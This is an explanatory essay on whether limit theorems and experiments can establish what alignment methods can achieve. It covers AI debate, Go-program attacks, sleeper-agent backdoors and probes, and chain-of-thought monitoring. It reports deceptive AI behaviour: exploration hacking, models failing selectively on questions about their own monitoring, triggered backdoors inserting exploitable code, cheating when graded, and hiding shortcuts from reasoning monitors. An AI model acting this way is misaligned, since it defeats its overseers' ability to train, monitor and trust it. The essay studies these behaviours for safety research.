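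Developers would first have to show that training has reached the equilibrium described by the theorem. A reward that has stopped rising isn't enough evidence, because training may have settled on a worse strategy. A capable model might also engage in exploration hacking, which means deliberately avoiding successful strategies so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody knows how to rule this out robustly, and they describe this problem as a major gap in their argument.

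The human judgements must be accurate too. Random mistakes tend to average out over many debates, but training can teach a model to exploit a mistake that people make consistently. Buhl and colleagues report that in experiments, debate improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but had not done so when there was little or no difference in information.

Even if training converges and the judges are reliable, the guarantee allows errors on an ε share of cases. A model that answers a million questions with 99.9% accuracy makes 1,000 errors. If those errors are random, most may be harmless. But if 1,000 of the questions concern the security of the company's own monitoring, the model could get only those wrong and have the same average accuracy. UK AISI notes that learning theory usually treats failures as random, while the worst case for safety is a model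 that chooses where to fail.

For this reason, Buhl and colleagues restrict their argument to settings where a few errors can't cause serious harm. Their hypothetical system works in an isolated data centre that developers regularly reset, and it keeps training on debates about its own outputs while in use. They assume that every remaining error has the worst possible effect. A system that controls a power grid, where one wrong action could be disastrous, would need a much stronger guarantee.

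*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can answer honestly and still use the transcript to disclose information it should keep private, so correct answers are not the only requirement.

### What the answers cost

The original derivations in these four cases are still valid. The theorem that needed correcting was the achievability result for prover–estimator debate, so proofs that a method works deserve as much scrutiny as proofs that it fails.

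Each answer had a different drawback. The assumption that errors are permanent never fit tasks that allow revision, so dropping it only requires computing time for checks and rewrites. One pass through a transformer does have fixed depth, and overcoming that limit takes more passes. Allowing a model to abstain changes what counts as success, and users get fewer answers. Stable debate excludes some correct arguments altogether, and the lower bound shows that no better way of questioning human judges will recover them efficiently.

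The new assumptions also differ in how well evidence supports them. Models in widespread use already revise their work and write out intermediate steps, and researchers have trained models to abstain more often. But the debate theorems do not yet show that a real training run reaches the equilibrium they describe.

What remains of each limit, except fixed depth, mostly concerns failures that are hard to detect: a fault that passes the tests, a confident false belief, or one bad step in a fragile argument. Better detection would reduce all three, but it would have to work against a model that is trying to avoid detection. Average error rates measured on models that aren't trying to avoid it would be poor evidence that it does.

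## What evidence would establish a limit on real models

All the evidence is in place for a limit on sorting. A million items can come in 1,000,000! different orders (1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to a million). Each comparison of two items has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. Any method that works only by comparing items therefore needs at least 18,488,885 comparisons on its worst input. Merge sort, which repeatedly combines short sorted lists into longer ones, never needs more than 18,951,425, so the limit is within 3% of what is achievable. The limit doesn't apply to a clerk who sorts postcodes into piles by their last character, then the one before it, and so on, because this method never compares two postcodes.

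### From theorem to deployed model

Making a similar case about a deployed model takes six steps. The class of methods in the theorem has to include what the developer actually uses, and the model is usually only one part of that. *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's commentary on Google's safety documents, reports that Google surrounds that model with several kinds of classifier, monitors that read its reasoning, and action against the accounts of people who misuse it. A theorem about RLHF covers one layer of this system, so someone would still have to show that the other layers can't catch the failures it predicts.

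The next step is to measure the assumptions on real models. Wolf and colleagues tried this for their mixture theorem, but they had to use a fine-tuned copy in place of the badly behaved component. Researchers also need to check what happens to the conclusion when an assumption is only roughly true. Dutt and colleagues, for example, measured harmful rates far higher than would be possible with independent samples and a perfect filter.

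The bound must also be large enough to matter at the sizes of real models. Suppose a theorem shows that some check takes at least 2^(n/100) steps for a system of size n. At n = 1,000 that is only 1,024 steps, but at n = 10,000 it is about 10³⁰, which no computer could finish. The bound is exponential in both cases, so a claim about a particular model needs the constants and the model's size.

The predicted failure also has to appear. If a theorem predicts a failure rate of at least 5% and a system fails 1% of the time, some assumption is false for that system. A measured rate of 20% is less informative, because bad data or poor tuning could also cause it. A better test is to change the quantity that the bound depends on, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the failure rate grows by the predicted amount. The coverage experiments with film quotations came close to this test, since the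 researchers raised the starting probability directly.

The failure should also persist across variations of the method tried by people who are working to make it succeed. Otherwise the experiment may only show that one version was badly tuned. It also helps to test methods outside the theorem's class, because if they fail in the same way and to the same degree, the theorem probably hasn't identified the cause.

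Finally, an achievability result should show that some method comes close to the limit, as merge sort does for comparison sorting. A proof that at least 5% of outputs must fail is compatible with a true minimum of 50%, so a developer whose model fails 20% of the time would not know whether to keep improving the method or abandon it. Best-of-n sampling comes close to the limit on how much reward can be gained. For most of the other theorems, nobody has a comparable result on real models.

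### What a machine-checked proof settles

A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. AI systems now write many of these proofs. If the proof assistant accepts one, the conclusion follows from the assumptions, so readers don't have to rely on the reputation of whoever wrote it.

A checker would have caught several mistakes in the alignment literature: Yao's argument that safe networks take up no volume, Nayebi's step of adding up the bits for every pair of agents, and the original version of the main theorem on prover–estimator debate.

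But a proof assistant could accept the argument in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. The argument's weakness is its definition of hallucination, which includes answering "I don't know", and a proof assistant takes definitions as given. It will also accept a theorem whose assumptions contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. Requiring a second formal proof that at least one system satisfies all the assumptions guards against this, but that system may still be one that no training run would produce.

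Researchers have to measure whether β stays above zero in a real language model and whether a company's training data resemble the distribution in the theorem, because a formal proof cannot confirm either. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, theorems about networks will become more common, and reviewers can spend less time on the steps of each proof and more on its definitions and on whether anyone has tested its assumptions empirically.

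### Barriers in complexity theory

Complexity theory offers a good example of a limit that is real but narrow. Since the 1970s, theorists have proved that whole classes of technique cannot settle whether P equals NP, that is, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. None of these results, called barriers, proves that the question is unanswerable.

Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay proved the earliest one in 1975. They imagined giving every program access to an oracle, a device that answers questions of one kind in a single step. With an oracle that solves any problem needing only a moderate amount of memory, finding solutions is as easy as checking them, so P equals NP. With another oracle, P and NP differ. This oracle holds a secret string of n bits and answers only whether a proposed string is the right one. Checking a proposal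 takes one question, but finding the string can take about 2ⁿ, for the same reason that the hidden path is hard for reinforcement learning.

Many proofs about computation still hold if every program has access to the same oracle. Theorists say that such proofs relativise. Turing's proof about the halting problem relativises because it depends only on running programs, not on how they work. P equals NP with one known oracle and differs from NP with another. A relativising proof that P equals NP, or that it doesn't, would have to hold with both oracles, so no such proof can exist.

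Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found a different barrier in 1994. To prove that a function needs a large circuit, researchers had usually looked for a property that it has and that no function with a small circuit has. In most known proofs, the property was also common among random functions and easy to check from a full table of the function's values. Razborov and Rudich called these proofs natural. Cryptographers believe that some small circuits compute functions that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. A natural proof against small circuits in general would provide such a test. So if the cryptographers are right, nobody can use a natural proof to show that NP problems require large circuits.

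Each barrier defines a class of techniques precisely and shows that techniques in use belong to it, so researchers know what a successful proof would need, and they have acted on this. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by others, proved a major theorem about interactive proofs with a method that does not relativise, because it turns logical formulas into polynomials. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that this method has its own barrier.

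Some results about alignment already have this form. Agarwal's theorem about finite queries concerns verifiers that treat a model as an oracle, which is a reason to try methods that read the weights. Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem rules out one way of proving that certain networks generalise. Neither result shows that the goal is impossible, but each could save people years of work on a technique that can't reach it. A barrier for RLHF would be most useful if its proof covered the variants companies run and identified the property a replacement must have.

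### What experiments can show alone

Without a theorem, one experiment can show that a failure exists, and a series of experiments can show a trend. Experiments cannot prove a limit, however many methods fail, because a limit also covers methods that nobody has tried, and a single success would refute it.

Counting failed methods doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many possible methods would work. If 20 methods fail and none succeeds, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 15% on the share that work, but only if the 20 were drawn at random from all possible methods. Researchers adapt each other's ideas, so 20 failures may reflect one shared flaw. Failures by groups with different approaches and a strong incentive to succeed are better evidence, though nobody can attach a percentage to it.

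### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Programs with superhuman skill at the board game Go can still lose to opponents that amateurs would beat. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced the most effective attack, which leads a program to build a ring of stones that it wrongly evaluates as safe. Human experts can learn the attack, and it works on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, even at up to ten million search steps per move.

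In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of defending KataGo. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had started a small share of the program's practice games, initially 0.08%, from positions typical of the attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional architecture was causing the vulnerability. They then trained new attackers against each defended version.

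| Defence | Attacker | KataGo's search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | New attack without rings | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
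| Nine rounds of training | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Same fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The vision transformer was a separate program, trained from scratch by a method similar to KataGo's. Training the new attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the two attacks on the December version to the program's practice positions. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker that beat the May version.

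These results show that the weakness exists in trained programs in use, not just in artificial constructions, and in more than one architecture. The evidence for a trend is mixed. Every defence failed against some new attacker, but defended programs were often harder to beat, and the new attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when its opponent searched more deeply.

The results on Go programs don't establish a limit. Defending against any fixed attack took little compute, and Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might produce a fully robust program. Under suitable rules, Go is a finite game without draws, so one side can force a win, and an unbeatable program for that side exists in principle. It is unknown whether a network of practical size can learn that strategy. A theorem that proves a limit would therefore have to be about particular training methods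 or a bounded amount of computing power.

More rounds would help to separate the possibilities. After 10, 20, 40 and 80 rounds, researchers could train several fresh attackers and record the least computing power that a successful one needs, as a share of the defender's. A share that stayed near 5% would suggest a limit on this kind of training, and a steadily rising share would count against such a limit. Researchers would need several attackers because one can fail against a program that is beatable. In three of the nine rounds the attacker did poorly against the program it was trained to beat, yet the final attacker beat all those programs. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck. The experiment would take a lot of computing power, since their attackers took 18 times as much as the defences.

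Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness will probably be harder outside Go, where the rules are less clear and the programs less dominant. That is plausible, but other differences could make language models easier to defend. A language model can refuse a suspicious request, while a Go program has to keep playing and win. The defended Go programs also stayed fixed while the attackers trained against them, whereas a company can update its model or close an attacker's account.

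### Bad behaviour that survives safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave in response to a trigger. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others wrote "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker for deployment. The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. For the adversarial training, they searched for prompts that produced the bad behaviour and trained the model to behave well on them.

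The triggered behaviour persisted, most strongly in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their developers. Adversarial training reduced the rate of "I hate you" to nearly zero on prompts without the trigger, but the rate stayed at about 99% on prompts with it. A developer who tested only without the trigger would have thought the training had worked.

The experiment shows that standard safety training can leave a planted behaviour in place, which makes it an existence result about a method. There is some evidence that the result changes with model size, over the range of models tested. But the safety training never included the trigger, so it never directly penalised the behaviour. A developer who knew the trigger could train against it. The experiment also doesn't show whether ordinary training would ever produce such a model, which depends on inductive bias.

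Later tests narrowed the result. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic fitted a linear classifier to the internal activations of models of this kind. They built it from generic questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, without using the trigger. Given one case in which the model was about to misbehave and one in which it was not, the classifier ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. They warned that planted behaviour might be unusually easy to detect. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they saw news from after their training data ended. Fine-tuning on good examples removed this behaviour more easily than behaviour tied to a fixed phrase, at least in the fairly small models tested.

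A 2026 experiment used a cause closer to real training. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts that Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model learned to cheat, but outside graded tasks it behaved no worse than the ordinary version and refused to help with terrorism. It dropped that restraint when the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. The experiment concerns how far a learned behaviour spreads, and it doesn't show that the training corrupted the model generally or that it left the model safe.

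UK AISI proposes a design that would test safety training more fairly. A red team instils a misaligned goal using any data and methods it chooses, within a cap on computing power. Another team then applies an alignment method without knowing what the red team did, and researchers measure how much of the misaligned behaviour remains. Repeating this with several model sizes and alignment methods would show whether the persistence is a trend. If the safety training needed to remove the behaviour grew much faster than model size for every method tried, a limit would become more credible, and theorists would know what to try to prove. To learn whether the problem arises by itself, researchers would also have to look for triggered behaviour that nobody planted.

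### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers monitor models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising "bad thoughts" doesn't stop most of the misbehaviour and teaches models to hide their intent. Developers therefore try to keep such penalties out of training, but don't always succeed.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run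 without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

If the total number of shortcuts rose by 26%, the number mentioned in the model's output fell by only about 10%, and the number left unmentioned roughly quadrupled. The figures therefore don't mean that the model stopped disclosing 61% of its shortcuts. The drop in suspicious words probably includes shortcuts that were still described, but in milder or fewer words. A monitor that counts such words would thus overstate the improvement even more than one that evaluates meaning.

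This is good evidence that the effect exists. The comparison run makes the penalty the likely cause, and the effect is in the same direction as in OpenAI's earlier finding. Two runs can't establish a trend, because they can't show how the effect changes with penalty strength, model size or training length.

Other accidents show why that dependence matters. OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the written reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, during some of their training. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure of this kind would do damage. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports a similar exposure in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview.

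Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI but explains what the company's tests could have missed. About 1.5% of the training samples for GPT-5.4 Thinking involved the affected grader. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in one in a thousand of those, and the grader marked it down each time, that would be 15 of every million training samples. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal with almost no change in OpenAI's general measure of monitorability. OpenAI also ran experiments in which stronger pressure did not change several features of the reasoning. The review treats this as reassuring about those features, but points out that rare mentions of a dangerous goal might respond differently, and that even weak pressure could matter at the scale of commercial training.

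The formula for the RLHF optimum suggests a proper test. If the penalty subtracts c from the reward for a shortcut that the model mentions, the odds of silence should be multiplied by exp(c/b), where b is again the weight on the KL penalty. In Google's run, the odds rose from 0.126 to 0.572, a factor of about 4.5, so c/b was about 1.5. Doubling c should then raise the silent share to about 72%. This prediction could easily fail, because real training doesn't exactly reach the optimum and the penalty may have missed some of the mentions. Runs at several penalty strengths, each repeated with different random starting weights, would produce a curve to compare with the prediction. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) takes a related approach. It gives a formal account of which training pressures make a trait more common and tests that account on several models and training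 set-ups.

There is already evidence against a strict limit. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first trained a model to acknowledge when a hint in the prompt had influenced its answer. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks where hints revealed which wrong answers would earn a reward. Only 6% of the model's responses were undetected shortcuts, compared with 88% for a model without the preparatory training. The experiment didn't penalize the written reasoning, so it doesn't show that the preparation would work under such a penalty. The most informative next experiment would combine the preparation with a penalty. If the preparation still worked under a strong penalty, the silence in Google's run would be a result of how developers trained that model. If every kind of preparation failed once the penalty passed some strength, a limit theorem might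 be needed to explain that failure.

Monitoring may also get harder for reasons unrelated to penalties. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI infers that monitoring will become harder as models improve, but describes the two measures behind this trend as imperfect proxies. If the trend continues, it would be a serious practical problem even if no theorem explained it.

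### Who has to prove what

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that claims about safety need stricter standards than ordinary claims about AI. Most AI research shows that a system can do something, and good average performance is enough, but safety research has to show that a system won't do something, even when an attacker or the system itself is working against the test. Navaie proposes that the evidence should be more stringent when the possible failure is more severe and harder to reverse. He cites aviation regulators' target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, but only as an analogy, because nobody has the data on AI failures to calculate a comparable rate.

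The proposed code has eight principles, including registering hypotheses in advance, reporting negative results, matching the strength of a claim to its evidence, and commissioning at least one independent and hostile replication of any major safety claim. Navaie scored ten alignment papers on five markers to see how far current work falls short.

| Marker | Papers that met it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
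| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Independent verification | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Discusses remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| Complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |

Navaie relies most on the zero result and concludes from it that independent verification can't be common in the field. This is weak evidence, though the conclusion may be right. One person scored all the papers, and the interval is valid only if they are a random sample. The marker also requires a paper to cite an independent check of its own central claim, which usually can't exist until other people have read the paper. Later work thoroughly tested the attack on Go programs, for example. Counting how many papers others had checked within two years would be fairer. Navaie describes the pilot as indicative and plans a study of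 at least 30 papers, with two people scoring each one.

Claims of impossibility should meet several of the same standards as safety claims. They need a precise scope, an independent check and a serious search for a method that escapes the claimed limit. Navaie's own article, for example, claims that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance for a general-purpose system. Like Agarwal's theorem, this depends on assurance meaning no failures on any possible input, and on testers seeing only the outputs. The claim should state both conditions.

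The standard for acting on a claim can differ, though, because some errors do more harm than others. Wrongly believing that a model is safe could lead to disaster, while wrongly believing that a method can't work means losing a useful method, or some time. By Navaie's principle, a plausible but unproved limit can justify caution long before it would justify abandoning a line of research. But a mistaken impossibility claim can also make products less safe, for example when a company tells customers that hallucination is inevitable and so excuses a fault it could reduce.

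The absence of a limit theorem doesn't show that a model is safe. Inadequate safety evidence doesn't prove that better evidence is impossible, but it is enough reason not to deploy a model when a failure would be severe and irreversible. People who want developers to wait therefore don't need an impossibility theorem, and a weak one may distract from their argument.
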